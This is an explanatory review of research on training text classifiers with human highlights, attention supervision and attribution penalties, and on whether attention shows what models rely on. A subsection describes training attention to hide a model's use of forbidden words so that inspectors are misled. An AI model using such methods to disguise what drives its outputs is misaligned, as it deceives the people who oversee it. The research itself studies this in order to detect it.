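They had no human rationales, so they derived marks from existing annotations. For the task of detecting whether a sentence mentions an event, they marked the words that name the event, such as "attack". On one collection of sentences, the share of marked words with a positive gradient rose from 62% to 99%, and the F-score rose from 71.3 to 73.0. On a second collection and on two sets of fill-in-the-blank questions, the F-score rose by 0.3 to 0.8 points. The networks were again small and convolutional.

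Deleting the marked words gives a better idea of how much the network relied on them. In the first collection, deleting them lowered the share of events the network detected by 41% with the penalty and by 33% without it. The penalty made the network rely more on the marked words, but by much less than the jump from 62% to 99% suggests.

A likely reason is that a condition on the sign is easy to meet, since a gradient barely above 0 is enough. The classifier that relies only on Marlow's name meets it without any training. Its weight on "tedious" is 0, so the gradient and the loss are also 0, and nothing in this loss discourages it from using the name.

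### Removing words and splitting the output

Another way to score a word is to remove it and see how the output changes. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) used such scores to train BERT in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*. BERT has attention, but their penalty does not involve it. The simpler of their two scores, called occlusion, is the change in output when padding replaces the word. Computing it requires another pass through the network but no gradient with respect to the input, so training needs only first derivatives.

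Occlusion includes everything a word contributes in combination with its neighbours. In the earlier example, f = x₁x₂, setting x₁ to 0 lowers the output by 6, so a penalty on this score also discourages the network from using the combination. The second score, sampling and occlusion, replaces the neighbouring words with alternatives drawn from a language model and averages the effect of removing the word over many such versions. If x₂ is 3 in half of the versions and −3 in the other half, removing x₁ has an average effect of 0. The penalty then does not discourage the combination, and the network can still learn that a group's name is hateful in some contexts.

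Kennedy and colleagues trained models on 24,353 posts from Gab and penalised the squared attribution scores of 25 words that name social groups, such as "muslim" and "black". They tested the models on other Gab posts and on 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contained these words. They assumed the articles were free of hate speech.

| Training | F-score, Gab | Accuracy, *New York Times* |
|---|---|---|
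| Labels only | 67.9 | 77.8 |
| Group words deleted from all texts | 63.4 | 89.8 |
| Occlusion penalty | 64.1 | 89.4 |
| Sampling and occlusion, strength 0.1 | 69.5 | 83.2 |
| Sampling and occlusion, strength 1 | 66.7 | 90.1 |

The occlusion penalty did about as well as deleting the words. Sampling and occlusion at strength 1 reduced false alarms on the news articles by as much, but lowered the Gab score by only 1.2 points instead of about four. This fits the idea that combinations of words carry useful information. The gain of 1.6 points on Gab at strength 0.1 is within the variation between runs. The two columns have to be read together because none of the news articles counts as hateful, so a classifier that never flagged anything would score 100% on them.

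*Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) uses contextual decomposition, which splits each layer's output into a part that comes from a chosen group of words and a part that comes from everything else. The first part of the final output is the group's score, so the method can also score whole phrases. The calculation runs alongside the normal forward pass, and training then needs only one backward pass. Rieger and colleagues report that the method adds little memory use, whereas even the simplest gradient penalties more than double the memory needed.

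To test it on text, Rieger and colleagues planted spurious features in sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and set a target of 0 for those features' attribution scores. In one version, every positive training sentence contained the word "text" and every negative one "video". A recurrent network trained on these sentences got 56.6% right on an unbiased test set, and adding the penalty raised this to 75.4%. When the planted words were "the" and "a", accuracy rose from 57.8% to 68.2%. With "he" and "she", it rose from 64.2% to 78.0% on test sentences that contained either pronoun. The improvements are large, but the researchers knew exactly which words to penalise because they had planted them.

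### Doing without a word list

A penalty on listed words may fail when the list is incomplete. Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* by removing "woman" and "women" from the list for Kennedy and colleagues' penalty and training on tweets labelled for misogyny. They compared the penalty with their own attention-based method, which needs neither a list nor human highlights. Their method rewards the network for spreading each token's attention widely, so that it represents a word like "girl" using its context.

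The measure of spread is entropy:

H = −Σⱼ αⱼ ln αⱼ

If a token puts all its attention on one of four positions, the entropy H is 0. If it gives each of them 0.25, H is 1.39, the maximum. Training subtracts a multiple of the average entropy in each layer from the label loss, which rewards spreading attention more evenly and is nearly the opposite of attention supervision.

The table gives results for the English tweets, in percent. AUC is again measured on template sentences, but here it is calculated for each identity term and then averaged.

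| Training | AUC, templates | F-score, test tweets |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, labels only | 71.0 | 69.6 |
| Sampling and occlusion, full list | 78.1 | 57.4 |
| Sampling and occlusion, two terms missing | 68.6 | 51.1 |
| Entropy | 80.1 | 70.9 |

With the two terms missing, the list-based penalty did worse than ordinary training on both measures. Even with the full list, the penalty reduced the F-score by 12 points, a much larger loss than Kennedy and colleagues had found on Gab. The entropy method maintained the F-score and had the best AUC. On Italian tweets, however, all three methods did slightly worse than guessing, with AUCs of 48.6% for the entropy method, 47.3% for ordinary training and 45.5% for the penalty with a machine-translated list.

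Like Vargas and colleagues, Attanasio and colleagues apply a second softmax to the attention weights, in this case before computing the entropy. In a ten-token text, a token with all its attention on one position then has an entropy of 2.23, close to the maximum of 2.30. The entropy therefore differs only slightly between narrow and wide attention, although training on it still changed the results.

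### Right words or wrong words

Forbidding words requires the developer to know which words are spurious. If they do, the method takes little annotation. Kennedy and colleagues' list of 25 words covered all of their training posts, so nobody had to highlight words in individual posts. The method works less well when a word is spurious in one text and good evidence in another, as Liu and Avci found with identity terms used as insults. It also does not make the network use the right words. A classifier that cannot use Marlow's name may instead use the name of a co-star who appears in the same films. Similarly, when Ross and colleagues trained successive networks on posts about religion, each relied on other words that fitted the training data.

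People must read each text to mark the right words, but they don't need to know which spurious features the data contain. However, rewarding a network for using good evidence doesn't stop it from also using bad evidence, as the loss from Ghaeini and colleagues shows. Attention targets partly avoid this because attention weights sum to 1.

A developer can combine the two approaches by treating every unmarked feature as forbidden. Ross and colleagues tried this on small artificial images that a network could classify from the corner pixels alone. When they penalised attribution to all other pixels, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples instead of almost 10,000. But the corners were sufficient in those images, whereas human highlights, like those in the Movies dataset, often leave out valid evidence.

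It is also unclear how well gradient-based targets work in pretrained encoders, where Ferreira and colleagues found that training on human highlights hardly changed the input-times-gradient scores. When a developer can name a spurious word, penalising that word has better experimental support than training on highlights, provided that the test data include texts in which the word is legitimate evidence. Highlights are more useful when nobody knows what the classifier has got wrong.

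## Does trained attention show what the model relies on?

Training can make a model's attention closely match human highlights, but it doesn't necessarily make the model rely more on the highlighted words. Whether it does depends on how attention weights relate to reliance in general, which researchers were already disputing in 2019 for attention trained without highlights.

### The case against ordinary attention

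In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested recurrent networks with one attention layer on top, the same basic design that Zhong and colleagues supervised. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should produce a different prediction.

They used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, to compare attention with gradients and with the effect of leaving out each word. On IMDb film reviews, attention had an average correlation of about 0.44 with gradients and 0.34 with the leave-one-out scores. For one of the two classes in a set of newsgroup posts, the correlation with gradients was only 0.07. When they replaced the recurrent layers with a network that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients on IMDb rose to about 0.67. Much of the disagreement therefore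 seems to come from the recurrent layers, which mix information from the whole text into each word's vector.

For the second test, they changed only the attention weights of a trained network. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised the word "waste", and the network gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. They found other weights that emphasised "was" instead and gave the same probability. A reader would take these two sets of weights for different explanations, even though they produce the same prediction. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

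In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used an easier test, checking only whether the weights show which vectors matter to the attention layer's output, regardless of which words those vectors got their information from. They set the highest weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted label changed. In recurrent networks that attend over the sentences of a text, it changed for 9% to 14% of texts, depending on the dataset. Zeroing the weight of a random sentence instead changed it for 2% to 5%. High weights are therefore informative, but most predictions stayed the same without the top-weighted sentence, partly because several sentences in a text often support the same label.

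They then removed items one at a time until the label changed. In 10 of the 16 models whose word vectors included context, removing items in order of their gradients changed the label with fewer removals than removing them in order of attention on more than half of the test texts.

### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but object to the swapped weights. A network learns its attention together with its other layers, so weights inserted afterwards don't belong to any trained model. Jain and Wallace also chose new weights for each review separately, and an average IMDb review has 179 tokens, which leaves many ways to arrive at the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that attention provides one explanation and need not be the only one, so a second set of weights with the same output doesn't make the first set wrong.

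They also tested whether the networks needed attention. On two news datasets, networks that gave every word equal weight did almost as well as networks with learnt weights (F-scores of 0.960 and 0.964 on one of them). This would explain why shuffling the weights has little effect there. On hospital records labelled for diabetes, equal weights lowered the F-score from 0.775 to 0.706.

For a fairer version of the swap, they trained complete new networks to imitate the original's outputs while attending to different words. The loss was

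difference in outputs − λ × KL(new attention, original attention)

How much attention can change without affecting predictions depends on the task. On IMDb, one of these networks had an F-score of 0.905, although its attention differed from the original's by 0.615 on a measure with a maximum of 0.693. An imitator trained without the second term scored 0.906. On the diabetes records, a similar difference in attention lowered the F-score from 0.779 to 0.690.

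Wiegreffe and Pinter then fixed the attention weights from these networks and used them in a simple network that processes each word on its own. On IMDb, the simple network's F-score was 0.905 with the original network's attention, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the imitator's attention. They conclude that ordinary attention captures something real about which words matter. But as in the experiments with teachers and students, weights can be useful to a second model without showing what the first one relied on.

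The IMDb result also supports the critics. The imitator predicted as well as the original, even though it attended to words that were little use to a network that doesn't use context. The most likely explanation is that its recurrent layers had carried information from the useful words to other positions.

Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves write that such results should give pause to anyone who wants one faithful interpretation from attention. Some researchers still make the more modest claim that attention is partially transparent. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), for example, presents attention over the sentences of a legal case as a useful explanation and checks it by removing the sentences with the most attention. Bastings and Filippova, cited in *Order in the Court* (2021), questioned in 2020 why researchers should care whether attention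 is faithful when other methods for scoring input words already exist.

### Training attention to mislead

Jain and Wallace changed attention by hand, and Wiegreffe and Pinter trained networks to attend differently from another network. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) had a more practical worry, that a developer could hide a model's use of words it shouldn't use. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, they added a penalty that keeps attention off a chosen set of words. This reduced accuracy surprisingly little across several models and tasks. The manipulated weights also misled people who saw them into thinking that the predictions of a model biased against gender minorities did not depend on gender.

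This penalty is very similar to attention supervision, since training attention to match human highlights also pushes it away from the unmarked words. If a model can keep using gendered words after a penalty has moved its attention away from them, it can also keep using an actor's name after training on highlights that leave the name out. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training rewards low label loss and human-looking attention, and a model can achieve both while relying on a spurious feature that gets little attention.

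### How a feature gets past attention

Suppose a network has one attention layer above a lower layer, and a single marked word in each review. Let x₁ be the evidence from that word, −1 for "tedious" and 1 for "gripping". Let s be −1 when Marlow's name appears anywhere in the review and 0 when it doesn't. The lower layer adds the name's information to the marked word's vector:

h₁ = x₁ + 3s

The attention layer puts a weight of 1 on this position, and the network labels the review negative if h₁ is below zero. The explanation loss is 0 because all the attention is on the word that people marked.

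A training review with "tedious" and the name gives h₁ = −1 − 3 = −4, which is correctly negative. A review of Marlow's first good film, with "gripping" as the marked word, gives 1 − 3 = −2, so the network labels it negative too, although its attention is entirely on "gripping". Without the name, the total would be 1 and the label positive. The output is three times as sensitive to s as to x₁, but the attention weights don't show this.

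The attention penalty is already 0, its minimum, so more training on similar reviews is unlikely to solve the problem. Raising λ makes no difference either, because λ only multiplies that penalty.

### Keeping vectors close to their words

If the trouble is that h₁ contains too much besides x₁, a developer can try to keep h₁ closer to x₁. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, tried several ways to do this in recurrent networks. One penalizes the squared distance between each word's original vector and its vector after the recurrent layer. In the example, this squared distance is (3s)² = 9 whenever the name appears, so the penalty pushes the coefficient of 3 towards 0. Another hides 15% of the words and trains the network to predict them as a second task, which encourages the vectors to keep information about individual words.

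Swapping attention weights often has no effect because, in an ordinary network, almost every position can have nearly the same score. The output is a weighted average of the scores that the classifier would give each position on its own. If three positions have scores of 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9, the output stays between 1.9 and 2.1 whatever the weights are. If the scores are 0, 0 and 4, the output can fall anywhere from 0 to 4, depending on the weights. Keeping the vectors close to their words moved the scores of neutral words towards the decision boundary, which is 0 in these examples.

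On IMDb, shuffling the attention weights lowered the F-score by 13.4 points in the ordinary network, 26.5 points in the network that also predicted hidden words, and 43.3 points in the one with the distance penalty. Before shuffling, the F-scores were 88.3, 87.5 and 87.1, so the changes themselves lowered the score only slightly. Simply attaching each word's original vector to its new one barely increased the drop from shuffling, to 14.0 points.

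These figures show that the networks came to depend more on where their attention was, but not that the word at an attended position supplied the information. Tutek and Šnajder say their method is not foolproof. The problem also gets worse with more layers. With three recurrent layers, shuffling lowered the ordinary network's score on IMDb by only 1.4 points, and with the distance penalty, the drop was 21.3 points instead of 43.3. They call these multilayer results far from conclusive. But BERT's base version has 12 layers, and much of its strength comes from combining each word with its context, so tying its upper vectors to single words could make it much less useful.

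### Tracing a word through every layer

Another way to deal with mixed vectors is to trace each word's influence up through the layers from the input. Ferreira and colleagues call a method local if it describes only one layer and global if it covers all or most of the network. Top-layer attention (the [CLS] row of the last layer, averaged over heads) is local.

Attention rollout is a simple global method. It averages each layer's attention table A over the heads and then mixes it in equal parts with the identity matrix I, which has a 1 for each token's link to itself and 0 elsewhere:

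Â = 0.5 A + 0.5 I

The identity matrix represents the residual connection, which carries each position's vector forward unchanged. Rollout multiplies the mixed tables of all layers together and takes the [CLS] row of the product.

Suppose that in the upper layer of a two-layer network, [CLS] attends only to "tedious". In the lower layer, [CLS] attends only to itself, while "tedious" puts 0.9 of its attention on "Marlow" and 0.1 on itself. Top-layer attention gives "tedious" a score of 1. Rollout averages each token's attention with a weight of 1 on the token itself, then multiplies the results across layers. After averaging, [CLS] has 0.5 on itself and 0.5 on "tedious" in the upper layer, and "tedious" has 0.55 on itself and 0.45 on "Marlow" in the lower layer. Multiplying gives 0.5 for [CLS], 0.275 for "tedious" and 0.225 for "Marlow", so "Marlow" gets 45% of the weight that falls on words.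 To lower that share, training has to change the attention in the lower layer as well.

A penalty on top-layer attention also sends gradients to the lower layers, because the top layer computes its attention from their output. But it only trains them to make marked words easy to pick out. It doesn't penalize them for adding information from other words to those positions.

Rollout can still miss the hidden feature because it ignores the size of the vectors that the attention weights multiply. A weight of 0.1 on "Marlow" can bring in a lot of information if the name's value vector is large. ALTI, a method from 2022, measures how much each input vector contributes to the output of a layer's attention block. It accounts for the value vectors and the residual connection, then combines the layers in a similar way to rollout. DecompX, from 2023, keeps a separate vector for each input word's share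 and carries these vectors through the entire encoder, including the feed-forward parts that the other methods leave out. In the example of h₁ = x₁ + 3s, this kind of decomposition would record −1 for "tedious" and −3 for "Marlow".

### One encoder, three penalties

Ferreira and colleagues used these methods to check what explanation regularisation changes. They trained BigBird-RoBERTa-base, a pretrained encoder that accepts long texts, on 6,920 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, and took the rationales from the treebank's phrase labels. They guided top-layer attention, rollout and input times gradient in separate experiments. ALTI and DecompX need too much time and memory to use in training, so they used them only as checks. The results are averages over 15 random seeds.

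The check works because a change in which words the model relies on should also show up under methods not used in training. If only the guided scores change, the model has probably learnt to reduce the explanation loss while still relying on the same words.

The table shows agreement with the rationales on held-out treebank sentences. Each figure is the probability, in percent, that a marked token scores higher than an unmarked one, so guessing would give 50. The constrained rows come from a second set of experiments, described below.

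| Training | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Input × gradient | ALTI | DecompX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 57.5 |
| Joint, top-layer attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 57.8 |
| Joint, rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 57.4 |
| Joint, input × gradient | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 57.6 |
| Constrained, top-layer attention | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 56.8 |
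| Constrained, rollout | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 81.3 |
| Constrained, input × gradient | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 64.8 |

With the usual joint objective, training on top-layer attention raised agreement from 35.6 to 78.6 for top-layer attention, but only from 57.5 to 57.8 for DecompX. Agreement for rollout and input times gradient didn't change much either. For ALTI, it rose by 5.5 points, more than it typically varies between runs, so the penalty may have had some effect beyond the top layer's attention weights. However, a layer-by-layer comparison found better agreement only in the top layer.

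Joint training on rollout or on input times gradient barely changed even the guided scores, although the network could produce better ones. When Ferreira and colleagues trained on the explanation loss alone, rollout's loss fell to 0.032, compared with 0.064 under joint training. Raising λ far enough brought the loss down to the same level, but it also raised the label loss, more for rollout than for top-layer attention. Making attention in one layer look human therefore interferes little with classification, but doing the same for influence through all the layers conflicts with classifying well.

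### Forcing the explanation loss down

For the second set of experiments, they stopped trading one loss against the other and instead imposed a limit:

minimise the label loss, subject to explanation loss ≤ b

They set the bound b close to the lowest explanation loss the network could reach. The procedure, called Lagrangian relaxation, adjusts the strength of the penalty during training.

Guiding top-layer attention had a similar effect to before, raising agreement to 87.6 on attention but leaving it at about 57 on DecompX. Guiding rollout raised agreement on every method and in all layers, with agreement on DecompX reaching 81.3. These models apparently did rely more on the marked words, but they were worse classifiers. The next table gives F-scores in percent, first on treebank test sentences and then on four out-of-domain collections.

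| Training | Treebank | Movies | Yelp | IMDb | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 94.4 | 91.0 | 94.4 | 91.2 | 83.9 |
| Joint, top-layer attention | 94.3 | 93.1 | 95.1 | 91.9 | 84.1 |
| Joint, rollout | 94.1 | 92.7 | 94.8 | 91.9 | 84.2 |
| Joint, input × gradient | 94.1 | 91.1 | 94.7 | 91.3 | 84.3 |
| Constrained, top-layer attention | 94.5 | 90.6 | 94.5 | 90.7 | 83.4 |
| Constrained, rollout | 91.1 | 89.6 | 92.4 | 89.2 | 81.4 |
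| Constrained, input × gradient | 91.6 | 75.8 | 89.0 | 83.4 | 80.0 |

Joint training on top-layer attention gave slightly higher scores than labels alone on all four out-of-domain collections. The 2.1-point gain on Movies is only about 1.6 times its standard error, estimated from the spread across runs, so it could be chance. The 0.7-point gain on Yelp is more reliable, at about 2.4 standard errors. Constraining rollout lowered the Yelp score by 2.0 points, which is much more than chance would explain, but the 1.4-point drop on Movies could be chance. The last row is the least reliable, because only about one run in three trained successfully with that constraint and the scores on Movies varied widely.

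### Do models improve because they use the right words?

Advocates of explanation regularisation usually argue that it helps models do better on new kinds of text by making them rely on the words people marked. In these experiments, joint training on top-layer attention brought small gains, but there was almost no sign that the models relied on different words. So if a model's attention matches the human marks more closely and its out-of-domain score also improves, a developer can't conclude that one caused the other.

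Ferreira and colleagues suggest a different reason for the gains. Some runs of ordinary training produce models that generalise poorly, and the penalty seems to make such runs less common. On Movies, the standard deviation across runs fell from 4.4 to 2.4 points. They don't establish why the penalty has this effect. It may simply make training more stable, in which case a target unrelated to human reasons might work equally well.

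They also looked for a correlation between individual runs' agreement with rationales and their out-of-domain scores, but found no clear one, whether they measured agreement on the treebank or on the out-of-domain texts. Developers therefore can't pick the run that will generalise best by choosing the one with the most plausible attributions.

These results don't show that relying on the right words makes a model worse. With rollout, the constrained models lost 3.3 points on the treebank itself, more than on any of the out-of-domain collections, which suggests that the constraint damaged the classifier in general rather than its robustness in particular. The constraint was also extreme, since it required nearly the lowest possible loss against a target that gives every unmarked token 0, including tokens that may help the model interpret the marked ones. A looser limit might improve reliance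 with a smaller drop in performance, and Ferreira and colleagues list finding a better balance as an open problem.

The change in reliance was also smaller on new texts. On 50 Yelp reviews, with rationales marked by correcting a language model's annotations, constraining rollout raised agreement on DecompX from 60.3 to 67.9. On the treebank, it raised agreement from 57.5 to 81.3. The constrained models had learnt to rely on marked words mainly in sentences like those in their training data, so their out-of-domain scores are an imperfect test of what such reliance would achieve.

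The study covers one task and one pretrained encoder. Sentiment may be a favourable case for highlights, because single words often express the judgement, or an unfavourable one, because pretrained encoders already handle it well. ALTI and DecompX did best on deletion tests, but those tests used the model trained on labels alone. Both methods might be less accurate on models trained with a penalty.

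Other designs have given mixed results. Rehman and colleagues' penalty is encouraging because it also changed LIME explanations, which the training had not targeted. It acted on the encoder's vectors instead of its attention weights, which may explain why it had a wider effect than a penalty on top-layer attention.

Developers can check their own models in the same way, by comparing attributions before and after training with a method that the loss doesn't use, and by editing test reviews so that the spurious word and the real evidence point to different labels. For the network with h₁ = x₁ + 3s, deleting Marlow's name from the good review would be enough to expose the problem.

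## When does training on human highlights improve accuracy?

Some experiments with pretrained models show clear accuracy gains from training on human highlights, and others show none. The gains are more common on texts unlike the training data than on texts similar to it.

### The best-supported gain

Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021), in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, trained BERT on the roughly 550,000 sentence pairs of e-SNLI. Most earlier attempts to raise accuracy with this dataset's explanations had failed.

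Stacey and colleagues built two targets for each pair. The first gives equal weight to every highlighted word. The second gives equal weight to every word in the pair that also appears in the annotator's written reason, except very common words such as "a" and "is". For example, for the premise "Wet brown dog swims towards camera" and the hypothesis "A dog is sleeping in his bed", the annotator wrote, "A dog cannot be sleeping while he swims." The matching words are "dog" in both sentences, "swims" and "sleeping", so each of the four gets a weight of 0.25. Stacey and colleagues then averaged the two targets. If the annotator had highlighted words only in the hypothesis, they used the second target alone, so that some attention would go to the premise.

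To choose which heads to supervise, they applied the penalty to each of the 12 heads in the last layer, one at a time, and ranked the heads by the resulting accuracy. They then tried supervising the top 1, 3, 6, 9 and all 12, and three worked best. Heads serve different functions, and training all of them to focus on the same words may interfere with some of those functions. The explanation loss was the squared difference between each head's [CLS] row and the target, averaged over the three heads, with a strength of 1.

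The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over 25 runs. The models trained only on SNLI pairs.

| Test set | Contents | Labels only | With penalty | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | pairs from the training source | 89.77 | 90.17 | 0.40 |
| SNLI-hard | SNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only model got wrong | 79.36 | 80.15 | 0.79 |
| MultiNLI, matched | pairs from another collection | 72.28 | 73.19 | 0.91 |
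| MultiNLI, mismatched | pairs from another collection | 72.52 | 73.36 | 0.84 |
| HANS | pairs on which shortcuts based on sentence structure fail | 56.83 | 58.42 | 1.59 |
| ANLI | pairs written to be difficult for models | 31.81 | 31.41 | −0.40 |

All five gains were statistically significant, although the one on HANS was not after correcting for the number of test sets. On ANLI, both models did about as well as guessing among three labels. The gain on SNLI was small, about 39 of the 9,824 test pairs, but with 25 runs of each model it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

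The choice of attention heads mattered less on unfamiliar texts. When Stacey and colleagues adapted Pruthi and colleagues' penalty, which averages all the heads, the accuracy gain on SNLI fell to 0.22 points, but the gain on MultiNLI barely changed.

### Is it the words people chose?

Any penalty on attention might help by making training more stable, as Ferreira and colleagues suggested for sentiment. Stacey and colleagues tested this by shuffling each target so that the same weights were assigned to random words. The shuffled targets lowered accuracy to 89.50% on SNLI, 78.84% on SNLI-hard, and 71.5% and 71.2% on the two MultiNLI sets. All four figures are lower than those of the model trained on labels alone, so the gains depended on which words received the weight. Random marks had also failed to help Pruthi and colleagues' BERT student when it was trained with an attention penalty.

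The same control suggests that more attention to the premise isn't enough by itself to explain the gains on SNLI-hard, where the hypothesis alone is misleading. Ordinary BERT attends mostly to the hypothesis, and supervision moves much of that attention to the premise. Stacey and colleagues suggest that this shift may be why the model improved. But the model trained on shuffled targets did worse on SNLI-hard, even though shuffling the weights within each sentence left each sentence's share of the target unchanged.

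Shuffling is a harsh control, however. Shuffled targets often fall on full stops and words like "the", and on different positions in every pair, so the network has no rule to learn. Human targets may help only because they draw attention to nouns and verbs. With three supervised heads, the share of the [CLS] token's attention on nouns rose from 28% to 44%, and the share on punctuation fell from 14% to 8%. Marking random nouns and verbs would be a fairer comparison. Such targets might do well, since Nguyen and colleagues' rule-based targets harmed classification on e-SNLI less than human highlights did.

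### Fourteen tasks and four models

Kamp and colleagues tested attention supervision much more broadly, using e-SNLI, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, two versions of HateXplain, and two versions of AURC-8. AURC-8 is a collection of sentences labelled by whether they make an argument about a topic such as the minimum wage. They also made eight tasks from collections with grammatical or name tags. One of these tasks is to decide whether a sentence names a person, with the name itself as the rationale.

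The models were two encoders, BERT and the newer ModernBERT, and two decoders, Pythia and GPT-Neo, all with 110 to 160 million parameters. Each was trained three times on each task, with and without a penalty on its last-layer attention. In the table, a gain is consistent if a bootstrap interval, computed by resampling the three runs, lies entirely above zero.

| Model | Tasks with a higher average F-score | Consistent gains | Arguments, familiar topics | Arguments, new topics | e-SNLI |
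|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 6 of 14 | 5 (83%) | +1% | +14% | 0% |
| Pythia | 7 of 14 | 3 (43%) | −7% | −7% | 0% |
| ModernBERT | 8 of 14 | 2 (25%) | +1% | −3% | −2% |
| GPT-Neo | 6 of 14 | 0 | −1% | −3% | −1% |

Across the 56 combinations of model and task, the score rose in 27, fell in 15 and stayed the same to the nearest percent in 14. Only 10 of the rises were consistent, and Kamp and colleagues warn that intervals from three runs are unreliable.

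For the same reason, BERT's result on e-SNLI doesn't contradict the gain that Stacey and colleagues found. Their increase from 89.77 to 90.17 is a gain of about 0.4%, which falls within BERT's interval of a 0.5% loss to a 1.2% gain, and three runs are too few to detect an effect that small.

Some large gains are also less useful than they look. ModernBERT's best result was a 22% improvement on HateXplain, which raised its F-score from 0.50 to about 0.61. BERT scored 0.66 on the same data without highlights, so switching to BERT could have helped more. Kamp and colleagues mostly used default settings, so the penalty may have been making up for poor training.

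### What an explanation has to add

Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, suggest a general reason for such mixed results. A pretrained model already contains a lot of knowledge and can often work out what a task requires from the text alone. On some tasks, human explanations may therefore add nothing that the model doesn't already know or couldn't infer.

Hase and Bansal distinguish three ways of using an explanation. A model can receive it as an input, learn to predict it as a target, or have it built into training as a prior, meaning a preference for some models over others. Attention supervision is a prior. They considered inputs the most promising use, so they built a system that looks up explanations of earlier examples and gives them to the model along with each new text. This raised accuracy from below 65% to above 95% on an artificial task they had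 designed to have controllable explanations, but it brought no improvement on e-SNLI and two other existing datasets.

Hase and Bansal conclude that these datasets fail at least one of six conditions their method needs. One condition, as Stacey and colleagues describe it, is that explanations must be relevant to examples other than their own. For instance, the explanation "A dog cannot be sleeping while he swims" doesn't help much with a sentence pair about a man playing a guitar. Attention supervision avoids part of this problem because it doesn't need to find a relevant explanation for each new text, which may be why it could improve accuracy on e-SNLI when retrieval didn't.

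If the argument about knowledge is right, highlights should help most when the model has little other information about the task, either because it has few labels or because the test texts differ from the training texts.

### Few labelled examples

Pruthi and colleagues' gains on film reviews halved when the number of reviews doubled from 600 to 1,200, and Bao and colleagues' clearest results came from only 200 reviews. On e-SNLI, highlights still improved accuracy with half a million labels, although the gain was only 0.4 points on familiar pairs.

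In practice, the choice is between paying for highlights and paying for more labels. Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-Test*, began with 1,000 labelled sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and timed crowd workers as they added labels and highlights. On average, workers took 141 seconds to label a new sentence, 110 to highlight a sentence that already had a label, and 263 to do both for a new sentence. The researchers then trained models on what workers could produce in various amounts of time, penalising the gap between the highlights and input-times-gradient scores.

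They report that 30 minutes of highlighting, enough for 16 sentences, helped about as much on average as 24 hours of labelling, enough for 615. This probably reflects noise more than the value of highlights. One of their tests pairs IMDb reviews with versions that people edited to reverse the label, and measures how often a model gets both right. The starting model scored 71.8%, compared with 72.2% after 30 minutes of highlighting and 71.6% after 24 hours of labelling. The standard deviations across the three runs were between 4 and 9 points, so neither highlighting nor labelling had a measurable effect on this test.

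With 48 hours, the figures were 73.4% for highlighting alone, 77.1% for new labels and 78.7% for new sentences with both labels and highlights. Highlighting alone was limited because workers would finish the original 1,000 sentences after about 31 hours. Doing both covered only 657 new sentences, compared with 1,229 for labeling alone, so the highlights made up for the missing labels and possibly added a little more.

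Joshi and colleagues also varied the share of the full training set that had highlights, and tested the models on the Movies reviews. When they chose the sentences with highlights at random, accuracy was 89.8% with no highlights, 92.4% with highlights on 5% of the training set, 86.2% with 15%, 89.8% with 50% and 95.5% with 100%. Much of this is probably variation between runs, since adding highlights is unlikely to help, then hurt, then help again. Accuracy was higher when they chose sentences on which the ordinary model's top attribution scores were low, at 96.5% with 5%, 95.3% with 15% and 93.5% with 50%.

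### New kinds of text

The evidence for a benefit on unfamiliar texts is stronger. Stacey and colleagues' gain was about twice as large on MultiNLI as on SNLI. On argument mining, Kamp and colleagues found that the penalty raised BERT's F-score from 0.69 to about 0.79 on new topics and from 0.81 to about 0.82 on familiar ones. A likely reason is that a classifier trained on a few topics, such as the minimum wage, learns their vocabulary, which helps with new sentences on those topics but not on others. Highlights might direct it to signs of an argument that are common to all topics. But Kamp and colleagues' other three models did worse on new topics with the penalty.

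In their main experiments, Joshi and colleagues trained models on treebank sentences that all had highlights. They tested 18 versions of the explanation loss, pairing each of three attribution methods with each of six distances. None brought a significant gain on treebank test sentences, but many did on reviews from other sources. The table gives accuracy in percent for the version that penalises the mean absolute difference between attention and the highlights, and for a version described below that uses word lists instead of highlights.

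| Training | Treebank | Amazon | Yelp | Movies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 |
| Attention, human highlights | 93.9 | 92.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 |
| Attention, word lists | 94.4 | 91.7 | 94.7 | 94.3 |

The most striking gain is 6.3 points on Movies, but it is only about 1.5 times its standard error. The results are averages of three runs, and the model trained on labels alone had a standard deviation of 6.8 points between runs. One or two bad runs of that model can make a penalty look much more effective than it is. Ferreira and colleagues found a much smaller gain in a very similar experiment with 15 runs.

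The IMDb reviews with reversed labels are a harder test because a model can't pass by recognising the film or the style of the review. With the attention penalty, the share of pairs on which the model got both versions right rose from 73.9% to 81.3%. On a similar test for sentence pairs, the result barely changed, from 16.8% to 18.0%.

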